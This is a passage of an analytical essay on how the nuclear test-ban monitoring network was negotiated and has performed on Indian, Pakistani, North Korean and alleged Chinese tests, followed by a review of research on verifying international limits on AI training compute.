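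Early in the talks, delegations agreed that member states should make the final assessment of an event, because a finding that a country had violated the treaty would be political as well as technical. They disagreed over how far the centre should go in preparing for it. The United States was afraid that a centre that identified suspicious events would take over the states' responsibility. Many non-aligned countries could not analyse the raw data themselves and wanted a bulletin that would let them take part in decisions. In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, an American whom the negotiators had asked to find a compromise, offered three options:

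- The centre would supply data without standard screening, and each country would filter and analyse them or have the centre apply that country's own criteria.
- The centre would screen events by criteria that the treaty organisation had agreed.
- The centre would also have experts evaluate the events that remained after screening.

If the centre did more of the work, each country would have less to do. Alewine estimated that a country would receive 50 to 100 megabytes a day under either of the first two options but only 5 to 10 under the third. Germany argued that it would be absurd for every country to build its own facilities to repeat work the centre could do best. It also denied that expert screening would be a judgement on compliance, since all three options involved some technical evaluation.

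Germany had the better argument on cost. But a country that depended on the centre's expert evaluation would have found it hard to dispute the result, and a government with good intelligence of its own would not have wanted an international official to announce a conclusion first. The outcome was closest to the second option. The centre uses objective criteria to screen out events that appear natural, then issues bulletins of the remaining events, and states decide what those events were.

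The GSE had followed much the same rule since the 1970s, and it had let seismologists from rival countries run a common system without agreeing on who was cheating. The science also supported the rule, because seismic data alone could not reliably distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

The disadvantage is that countries with equal access to the data are not equally able to use them. A government that wants an inspection must present a convincing technical case to the Council, and Ringdal and colleagues warn that developing countries may find this difficult. Norway relies on NORSAR, which gives the government more detailed assessments of suspected tests than the Secretariat has authority to provide. NORSAR has an obvious interest in preserving national expertise, but it is hard to see how a country without such expertise could question another's analysis.

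### Three networks designed during the talks

The IMS also has hydroacoustic stations that detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations that detect radioactive particles and gases. No group like the GSE had worked on these methods. Ringdal and colleagues report that there was little shared international knowledge of them, so Marshall's experts first had to reach a common understanding of what each could do.

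The negotiators worked quickly, broadly agreeing on the four technologies by the end of 1994 and on most of the details a year later.

| Network | Stations listed at the end of 1995 | Stations in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 100 to 150 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 70 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 75 to 100 | 80 |

The long seismic programme helped negotiators only a little in reaching agreement. By October 1995 they had settled the number of primary seismic stations but were still arguing over radionuclide monitoring. Russia wanted 20 fixed stations and three aircraft to investigate suspicious events, while the United States, France and Britain wanted 75 to 100 fixed stations. But by the end of the year Marshall thought he had consensus on the hydroacoustic and infrasound networks as well as the primary seismic one. The delegates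 were still bargaining over the auxiliary seismic stations, on which they had specifically asked the GSE for a proposal.

This suggests that governments can write a monitoring network into a treaty without twenty years of joint research. But the comparison is imperfect because the designers of the newer networks already had the seismic system as a model. They could send their data to the centre the GSE had tested, over similar communication links, and they worked with people who had spent years arranging such exchanges. Without the GSE, all four networks might have taken longer to design.

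Several governments had also used the newer methods for years but had shared little of what they learned. The United States, for example, used air sampling in 1949. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Norway had an infrasound station at Karasjok as part of its intelligence cooperation with the United States, which the public learned about only in 1997. The experts therefore had much national research to draw on, though no international group had tested it.

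Underground explosions were also the hardest to verify, and verifying them depended mostly on seismology. Errors in the design of the seismic network would have done more damage than a poor choice of infrasound sites. A shorter programme might have been enough for the other networks but not for the seismic one.

Negotiators also considered adding satellites and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, as China and Pakistan wanted. They rejected a dedicated satellite system largely because of its cost, and many delegations thought satellites should remain a national responsibility. The lack of joint research probably counted against these proposals, but it cannot have been decisive, since infrasound was included without joint research.

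The network took years to build after negotiators agreed on the number of stations. Norway's two primary seismic stations were certified in 2000 and 2001. Its radionuclide station followed in 2003 for particles and 2012 for gases, and its infrasound station in 2013. The seismic stations were ready first partly because the GSE tested with real stations, which encouraged governments to build and improve them before there was a treaty. But the dates make this preparation look more valuable than it was. The two arrays already existed, and the infrasound station was late partly because a land dispute forced it to move 300 km from Karasjok.

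### Did the research bring about the treaty?

Ringdal and colleagues consider the GSE's three worldwide tests to be the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. They attribute the negotiations to "a window of political opportunity" and do not claim that the tests produced the treaty.

Three political changes led to the test-ban negotiations. The Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States and the United Kingdom in 1992, so a ban would require less of them than before. The members of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also due to decide in spring 1995 whether to extend it. Most countries had given up nuclear weapons under that treaty, and many of them wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing in return. ACRONYM reports that non-aligned governments wanted to finish the test ban by April 1995 because they feared losing their leverage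 once the extension was settled.

These changes explain the timing much better than the research does. The GSE had existed for more than 17 years when the negotiations began. It delivered its first two reports while the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were holding separate test-ban talks, which collapsed in 1980 after changes of government in Washington and London. The group then ran its first worldwide test and redesigned the network while the American government wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons.

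Better monitoring was evidently not enough to bring about a comprehensive ban. The network improved a great deal between 1984 and 1991, which could suggest that governments were waiting for a good enough system before they agreed to negotiate. But Richards and Zavales calculate that by the end of the 1960s seismologists had already reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, and no comprehensive ban followed.

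The decision on which explosions to ban is further evidence that politics mattered more. The negotiators designed the IMS around explosions of about 1 kt. If monitoring had determined the scope of the ban, they might have been expected to permit tests too small to detect. The nuclear powers did discuss such limits:

- The United States wanted to allow 1.8 kg, over 500,000 times less than 1 kt.
- Britain favoured 40 to 50 kg.
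- Russia wanted at least 10 tons.
- France reportedly wanted 100 to 300 tons.

They could not agree on a figure. In June 1995 President Chirac announced that France would resume testing, which caused an international outcry. On 10 August France proposed a ban without exceptions, and President Clinton followed a day later. A panel of American experts had told his government that tests below 1 kt would do little to keep its weapons safe. None of this depended on a better estimate of what the network could detect. Russia cited the zero limit as a reason for wanting stations at the test sites, so in this case the choice of ban influenced the demand for monitoring.

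Test programmes and elections also affected when the talks could end. China wanted to continue testing and held its last test in July 1996. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, presented the final text on 14 August. India and Iran prevented the Conference on Disarmament from adopting it by consensus, so Australia took the same text to the United Nations General Assembly. The research was not enough to overcome these objections or to secure every ratification the treaty needs, nine of which are still missing.

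The claim that the GSE caused the treaty is therefore weak. Some seismic capability was probably necessary, as the limited treaty of 1963 suggests, but most of that capability came from national programmes such as Vela and NORSAR. The GSE contributed by showing that many countries could combine their stations into one system.

It is more plausible that the GSE made the treaty quicker to draft. The negotiators needed just over two and a half years from mandate to final text. They could skip most of the work that had taken the GSE three years from its first meeting to a set of working instructions, and another five to its first full test. However, they had agreed on the primary seismic stations ten months before Ramaker's final text, while inspections, the Council and entry into force were still in dispute. So finishing the seismic design even sooner would not have produced an earlier treaty.

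The GSE probably sped up the negotiations mainly by preventing a delay, which could have mattered because the opportunity might not have lasted. In October 1995 ACRONYM reported fears that China would hold up the talks until the American elections of November 1996 produced an administration opposed to the ban. An unfinished monitoring system would have given any reluctant government a respectable reason to wait. Nobody can say whether one would have used it, and how quickly the experts designed the other three networks suggests they could have produced some kind of seismic plan in time.

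The evidence is strongest for the claim that the research improved verification. If the three powers had concluded a treaty in 1979, they would have had the seismic design whose weaknesses the 1984 test exposed. By 1994 the GSE had replaced that design with one that used continuous waveforms and a single centre, and the negotiators adopted both features.

Some of the improvement would have happened without the group. Computers and communications had advanced so much that hardly anyone designing a network in 1994 would have chosen telex. But the four centres in the 1991 test disagreed even with faster links, and without that test the negotiators might well have accepted several centres as a harmless political concession.

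The treaty is less specific where the GSE had little experience, as in screening out natural events. Ringdal and colleagues describe the text on screening as "rather vague", and the Preparatory Commission had to return to the question after governments had signed the treaty.

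## How the network has performed on real explosions

India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature. The first tests came while the prototype centre in Arlington was still running. India announced three simultaneous underground explosions on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan responded with its own tests, announcing five simultaneous explosions on 28 May and one on 30 May.

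Stations around the world recorded clear signals on three of those four days. The US Geological Survey gave the event of 11 May a magnitude of 5.2, which is about 10 kt by the Semipalatinsk formula, while India claimed more than 50 kt. The survey gave the event of 28 May a magnitude of 4.8, which could correspond to a yield from about 3 kt, in crust like that of Semipalatinsk, to about 12 kt, in crust like Nevada's. Seismologists also could not confirm from the records how many devices each country had fired, because the waves from simultaneous explosions at one site arrive together.

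No station is publicly known to have recorded the explosions of 13 May, not even one in northern Pakistan several hundred kilometres away. India put their combined yield at about 0.8 kt. An explosion of that size tamped in hard rock would have a magnitude of about 4.4. Even if soft ground had cut the effective yield tenfold, the magnitude would have been about 3.6, which was the prototype's 90% threshold in its best-covered regions. Either the ground weakened the signal even more than that or the explosions were much smaller than India announced.

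### The small test of October 2006

North Korea announced its first nuclear test six days before carrying it out on 9 October 2006. At the time, fewer than 60% of the treaty network's stations were contributing data. In *North Korea*, Pearce describes how the data centre in Vienna handled the event. He headed the centre's monitoring and data analysis section, so he had an interest in the system looking good, but he gives details that others could check.

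The centre's computers produced an automatic list of events for each 20-minute period and issued it within two hours. An event needed signals from only two primary stations to be listed, and some entries were not real events. More than ten primary stations recorded the North Korean explosion. The error ellipse for its location covered 2,389 square kilometres, more than twice the area the treaty allows for an inspection.

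Analysts then added data from one more primary station and several auxiliary ones, which reduced the ellipse to 880 square kilometres. This was a good result for such a small event, since the prototype had achieved an ellipse under 1,000 square kilometres for only 28% of events between magnitude 4.0 and 4.5.

The centre's final magnitude estimate was 4.08, equivalent to 0.32 kt by the Semipalatinsk formula or 0.48 kt by the formula for small explosions at a fixed depth. *North Korea's first nuclear test*, a compilation on the personal website Johnston's Archive, gives a range of 0.2 to 1 kt. The network was only partly built, but it had located an explosion smaller than the size of about 1 kt that the negotiators had designed it around.

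The surface waves were too weak to measure, so analysts could not use the standard comparison of surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes. But the array at Wonju, in South Korea, had recorded a magnitude 3.93 earthquake in 2002, within 80 km of the explosion site. The explosion had a large, abrupt P wave and much weaker shear waves than the earthquake. In a region without such a recording, analysts would have had less evidence that the event was an explosion.

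The centre issued its reviewed bulletin late on 11 October, within the time planned for when the treaty is in force. Two hours later it issued a second, automatic bulletin that screened out events resembling natural ones. Of the more than 100 events that day, ten remained, including the North Korean explosion. Governments could easily tell which of the ten was the explosion because North Korea had announced it.

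The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the network from Vienna, called the event an unplanned test of the network's reliability. But it also acknowledged in its annual report for 2006 that the centre took staff off other work to finish the bulletin, and that the result showed only what the centre could do in exceptional circumstances. The centre would have no reason to make that effort if a government tested in secret.

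### Five larger explosions

North Korea's later tests were all bigger, and the network was more complete by then. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021) lists the data centre's magnitudes and error ellipses for all six tests. The station counts and reporting times come from the CTBTO's accounts of each test, which do not always count stations in the same way.

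| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Yield, Semipalatinsk formula | Seismic stations | First automatic results | Error ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.08 | 0.3 kt | over 20 | under 2 hours | 880 km² |
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 1.2 kt | over 60 | about 1.5 hours | 265 km² |
| February 2013 | 4.92 | 4.2 kt | 94 | just over 1 hour | 180 km² |
| January 2016 | 4.81 | 3.0 kt | 77 | about 1 hour | 193 km² |
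| September 2016 | 5.09 | 7.1 kt | over 100 | no time given | 153 km² |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 145 kt | 131 | about 1 hour | 109 km² |

The yields in the table are rough, because the formula comes from a different site and doesn't account for how deeply North Korea buried its devices. NORSAR later estimated the 2017 test at about 250 kt. Early magnitudes for that test varied even more. 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) reports that the US Geological Survey first announced 5.2 and soon raised it to 6.3, while the CTBTO and NORSAR started at 5.8. The Semipalatinsk formula gives 10 kt for magnitude 5.2, 63 kt for 5.8 and 290 kt for 6.3. The stations detected the explosion easily, but a yield estimated on the first day would have been unreliable.

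A smaller event followed the 2017 test by eight and a half minutes. Analysts quickly established that it occurred at about the same place and was not an explosion. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), updated in April 2018, attributes it to the collapse of the cavity left by the test. By then the network had also recorded more than 30 aftershocks.

### Radioactive evidence in two cases out of six

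Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. The network can confirm that only if radioactive material reaches one of its air samplers. According to CTBTO specialists who studied the 2006 test, the nearest samplers for radioactive particles, two in Japan and one in Alaska, found nothing relevant, even when laboratories measured the filters again. A well-contained explosion traps its particles underground, but some of its xenon gas may leak out.

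Only ten of the 40 planned xenon detectors were working in October 2006, all of them experimentally and none near North Korea. Specialists used weather data to predict that gas from the test site would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, some 7,500 km away, on 22 October and peak there on 23 and 27 October. The detector there recorded raised levels of xenon-133 on 21 and 25 October, with lower values in between. By then, between a tenth and a fifth of the original xenon-133 would have remained.

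The prediction was two days late, but the double peak matched. The specialists checked whether the gas could have come from nuclear facilities closer to Yellowknife, and concluded that a release typical of a 1 kt explosion in Korea was the most realistic source. This was good evidence that the test was nuclear. It was weak evidence of when the gas had escaped, because the calculations gave the same double peak for releases up to two days later.

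By North Korea's 2009 test, the network had 22 xenon detectors, some of them in the region. The CTBTO hoped to find xenon within days instead of weeks, according to *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009), a press release reprinted by Scoop. But the CTBTO's later overview of North Korea's six tests, *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, reports radioactive traces only from the 2006 and 2013 tests.

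The network detected traces of radioactive xenon about 55 days after North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia. Xenon-133 goes through about 11 half-lives in that time, leaving about one part in 2,000. Weather calculations identified the test site as a possible source. But a CTBTO expert quoted in Scoop's *CTBTO Detects Radioactivity Consistent with Nuclear Test* said a reactor could have produced the gas under certain conditions, although he knew of no such release. The overview now presents the finding as confirmation of nuclear fission, which also occurs in reactors.

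After the January 2016 test, the detectors measured gas that might have come from the explosion. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) calls these readings inconclusive. The 2017 explosion, by far the largest, left no detectable radioactivity.

Adding detectors did not make xenon evidence reliable, because a tester can contain the gas and the weather may carry it away from the samplers. North Korea's announcements removed most of the doubt that missing xenon would otherwise have left. If a government denied a test, a clear seismic signal without xenon would show that a suspicious explosion had occurred, but not whether it was nuclear. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate such cases, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force.

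### Present capability and earlier forecasts

The network detected all six North Korean tests, but this is weak evidence of its threshold because even the smallest test was well above it. The curve that NORSAR fitted to data from the Group's 1991 trial gives an event of magnitude 4.08 in the northern hemisphere about an 80% chance of detection. In 2006, more than 20 stations recorded a North Korean test of that magnitude. This was an improvement, but it applies to a closely watched site in a well-monitored region.

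In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences expected the full network to detect and identify explosions down to about 0.1 kt in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It thought an evader could not confidently hide more than 1 or 2 kt, even with decoupling. A second National Academies report, in 2012, put the worldwide detection threshold for tamped explosions well below 1 kt.

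On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO itself gave a more cautious figure, stating that the smallest explosion the network could detect was about 500 tonnes, or 0.5 kt (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later, it gave the same figure for identifying events consistent with a nuclear test, which is a harder task (CTBTO, 2026). By then it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

In hard rock, 0.5 kt corresponds to a magnitude of 4.1 or 4.2, about half a unit above the prototype's threshold in its best-covered regions. That is roughly the margin needed for identification, so the two figures agree quite well. The CTBTO's figure also has to cover the whole world, including regions where the network is less sensitive.

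Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, examines more than 5,000 events since 2003 in north-western China and its surroundings. He estimates that the data centre's reviewed bulletin is complete there only above about magnitude 4.0. This corresponds to a yield of 0.25 to 0.4 kt, two to four times the Academy's forecast for Asia. The comparison makes the forecast look a little less accurate than it was, because the network had far fewer stations in the early years of his data.

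Part of the limit comes from the centre's rule that an event needs at least three primary stations to enter the reviewed bulletin. This keeps out false events, but also real ones that only one or two stations recorded. Seismologists can find some of these by searching the recordings for a close match to an earlier event from the same place. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) describes how, two days after North Korea's fifth test, two arrays, one in Russia and one in South Korea, detected a magnitude 2.1 aftershock that the automatic system had missed.

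Kitov and his two colleagues later used the same method to look for hidden tests at the site. They searched recordings from 2009 to 2016 and found only a few small events after the third and fourth announced tests, including one group more than a year later. The signals closely resembled known aftershocks, so the seismologists attributed them to collapsing cavities. The search provides much stronger evidence about this one site than the general threshold does. But the method requires recordings of earlier events nearby, which monitors might not have if a government tested somewhere new.

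### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of using decoupling to conceal its testing. According to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

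The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion. He also ruled out a mining blast and an earthquake, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

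Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

On 17 February, the CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. This is compatible with its first statement, since a signal too weak to classify does not show the characteristics of a nuclear test. But anyone who had read only the first statement might have thought that the stations had recorded nothing.

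The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, but locations calculated from such weak signals can be badly wrong. NORSAR found a signal from the Lop Nur region but said it could not locate the source precisely.

NORSAR also found that the P waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. However, it had only one good station, and an earthquake can look the same from one direction. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that there was no strong conclusive evidence (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

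The public evidence supports Dando's caution better than Yeaw's certainty. Yeaw may know more, since he referred to additional data, but he has not published any. Seismologists could say much more about a larger, magnitude-4.8 event near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from several stations and found them more like earlier earthquakes in the region than like China's past nuclear tests.

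Other evidence has not settled whether the alleged test took place. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* neither supports nor disproves the allegation. Kitov reprocessed three days of network data for the region, knowing only the date of the alleged test. His program found 30 events, only one of which was already in the reviewed bulletin, and no analyst has confirmed the other 29. He attributes most of the 30 to mining and other industry. Twenty of them occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, apparently UTC. The alleged test also fell within those hours, so its timing does not rule out an industrial blast.

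### What seismology can settle at very low yields

The yield of an explosion of magnitude 2.75 depends mainly on whether it took place in a cavity. The estimates below use the fixed-depth formula and assume that hard rock at Lop Nur transmits seismic waves as well as hard rock at Semipalatinsk does. The reduction factors come from Liang's summary of the 2012 report, except the one for the tunnel, which comes from Kitov, who cites experiments with chemical explosives.

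| Setting | Reduction in signal | Yield at magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamped | none | about 22 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 110 to 220 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 450 to 900 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | about 1,600 tons |

The salt case is unlikely because China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. The Semipalatinsk formula would reduce the tamped yield to about 5 tons and the others in proportion. The network's data therefore rule out a tamped explosion of several hundred tons at that time, which would have had a magnitude of about 4. They are compatible with a decoupled explosion of that yield, a very small tamped one, a mine blast or an earthquake. Roughly 100,000 earthquakes a year worldwide are at least as large as this event.

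Tests of this size could still be useful. Liang reports that, according to the 2012 study, explosions under 100 tons can help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and 1 kt can help improve implosion designs. The treaty also bans much smaller explosions that seismic monitoring has no prospect of detecting. A 1.8 kg explosion, which American negotiators once wanted to allow, would have a magnitude below zero by the fixed-depth formula.

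An inspection might have settled the question in 2020 if the treaty had been in force. But inspectors would have needed a better location, because the CTBTO's two estimated positions are too far apart to fit in a circle of 1,000 square kilometres. By the time the United States made its accusation more than five years later, any radioactive xenon or argon-37 had long since decayed.

The public knows about the signal because of two decisions made in the 1990s. The GSE switched to continuous waveforms, which let NORSAR examine the recording for itself. The nuclear powers also struck a bargain to promote Makanchi to the primary network, and the array there, PS23, is the station that recorded the signal.

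Better measurements of small explosions might narrow the range of yields. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled nuclear explosion. The results could show how much a tunnel weakens a signal, but not whether the June 2020 event was nuclear.

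## What AI verification research has shown so far

Verifying an agreement about AI means checking what another party claims about the systems it develops or uses. One of the simpler rules to verify would require developers to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Developers would not have to declare inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests.

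A US executive order of October 2023, cited in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips and 290 days on 10,000.

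*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared computation produce the declared model? Does that model have the properties its developer claims? Can the operators of known data centres account for all their computing? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? A declaration rule depends mostly on the last two. The fourth resembles the search for secret underground tests, because in both cases the verifier does not know where to look.

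### Expert assessment

In its June 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, considered a scheme very close to the declaration rule. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access. The board judged this technically feasible. But the check is only useful if the company renting out the chips is independent of the developer, because a developer with its own data centres would be checking its own notification.

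The board was much less sure about building checks into the hardware. Experts' views ranged from reaching production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility".

In July 2025, the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The report compares what governments could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort, and puts rules on data-centre computing in the second group. It deliberately makes assumptions that favour a cheat, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. It also assumes that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute a capable model needs, in which case a threshold of 10^26 operations would gradually stop covering the models it was meant for.

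Scher and Thiergart (2024) gave more specific estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey produced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that favours international limits on AI. They rated counting the chips in a data centre as highly feasible within a year. They estimated that a system that locates chips by timing their replies to servers in known places would take two to four years. They thought that most of the methods surveyed needed years of development but that physical inspections could often make up for missing technology.

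These assessments are not fully independent, because several of the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Baker and Harack reports, and Scher also contributed to the Harack report. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Robert Trager all took part in the expert roundtable that informed the UN brief. The assessments' agreement that data-centre rules could become verifiable therefore partly reflects the view of one small community. Most of these estimates were also made before anyone had published measurements of how well the methods work against an operator who is trying to cheat.

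### Counting chips and accounting for their time

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

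The last three need little new technology, and governments could start using them soonest. But nobody knows how well they would work if a government chose loyal staff and let few people know about a secret project.

The technical layers depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, check their unique identifiers, and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them. To check whether a country had declared all its chips, they would need production records from the factories. Only a few factories would need monitoring. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to start from governments' declarations.

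Missing chips are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100s would mostly be detectable if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect. If someone did try to hide a facility, inspectors could not rule out one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A facility at the upper end of that range could perform more than 10^26 operations in a month. This is the most serious gap in verifying the declaration rule, and better monitoring of declared data centres would not close it.

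Operators of known data centres could keep a record of what every chip did, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. An operator would need to account for only enough chip time to show that the rest is too little for a forbidden run. A data centre with 50,000 chips has about 18 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 operations would use 16% of them. An operator who accounted for 90% would therefore show that no such run took place there that year. However, if developers can train one model across several data centres, ten such operators who each left 10% unaccounted for would together have enough chip time for six undeclared runs.

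Limits on network bandwidth would make it harder to combine chips in this way. During training, chips must keep exchanging large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights. Text inference produces much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow connections outside it. One pod working alone would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations.

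Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code, and the equipment would need only small changes to existing technology. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. Its main drawbacks are that a limit strict enough to prevent training could also prevent inference with images or video, and that developers might find ways to train with much less communication.

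### Re-running samples and proving results

An operator could falsify the records of chip use. To guard against this, a verifier could choose some of the declared work at random and run it again. The calculation of how many samples are necessary is in Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

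P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1% of the records. If the operator falsifies only 0.1%, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much work the data centre does. To hide a run of 10^26 operations in the data centre with 50,000 chips, the operator would have to falsify the records for 16% of the chip time, and 20 checks would have a 97% chance of exposing it.

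These figures assume that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will choose and that re-running a false record always shows that it is false. The second assumption is weaker. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

Honest records can also fail. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so two runs of the same program can produce slightly different outputs. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce inference exactly if the operator records five things:

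- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together

Only the last of these changes during inference. He reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a fairly small language model, with software he had not optimised for speed. Reproducing part of a training run across thousands of chips would be a much larger job.

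The verifier needs somewhere to re-run the work without learning the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. Both sides would see the result of the check but not the data inside the centre.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for such a place. It lets an operator prove cryptographically that a stated computation gave a stated result, without revealing the private data behind it. But these proofs take a long time to produce. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself takes a fraction of a second, so the proof took thousands of times as long.

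Sampling would keep the proving time manageable, because 300 such proofs would take one chip just under three days. But zkLLM proves inference, and a declared training run is a different computation. Most of these proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, and they calculate with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding on an AI chip. Cankaya treats proofs as a second choice until they improve.

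### Equipment for existing data centres

Governments that want an agreement soon could not wait for new chips. Harack and colleagues think new on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, while separate devices might need only months of concentrated work. Cankaya's June 2026 paper is the most detailed proposal for such devices. He assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies, that the operator wants to cheat, and that the verifier wants to steal secrets.

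The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate it, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data or find different data that would match. An operator who hands over a hash is therefore committed to the data without having revealed them. The system would work as follows:

1. Network taps on the cables leaving a group of AI servers copy all the traffic and calculate hashes of it.
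2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator stores the data and can recalculate the hashes to make sure that the taps send nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three computers re-run the work. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the third.
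5. If their conclusions agree, a very short result goes to both sides.

When everything is in order, the verifier might learn no more than which hashes passed. The design also does not require either side to trust the other's chips. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival governments could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. In his system, both sides need to inspect only parts with no computing logic, such as the glass splitters that duplicate a beam of light.

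*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between the AI servers and the outside world. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026), the verifier uses similar records of traffic to test how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room in the traffic to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

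Some of the hardware exists because other industries need it. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, used 60 network devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Other parts do not exist in a suitable form. For example, the system needs a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but the most advanced one Cankaya knows of uses a reprogrammable switch, which would be too easy to tamper with under a treaty. The operator would also have to block other ways of getting information out, such as radio signals and power lines.

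Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has measured the cost of a complete system. His estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from users' requests, but he lists the actual composition of the traffic as an open question.

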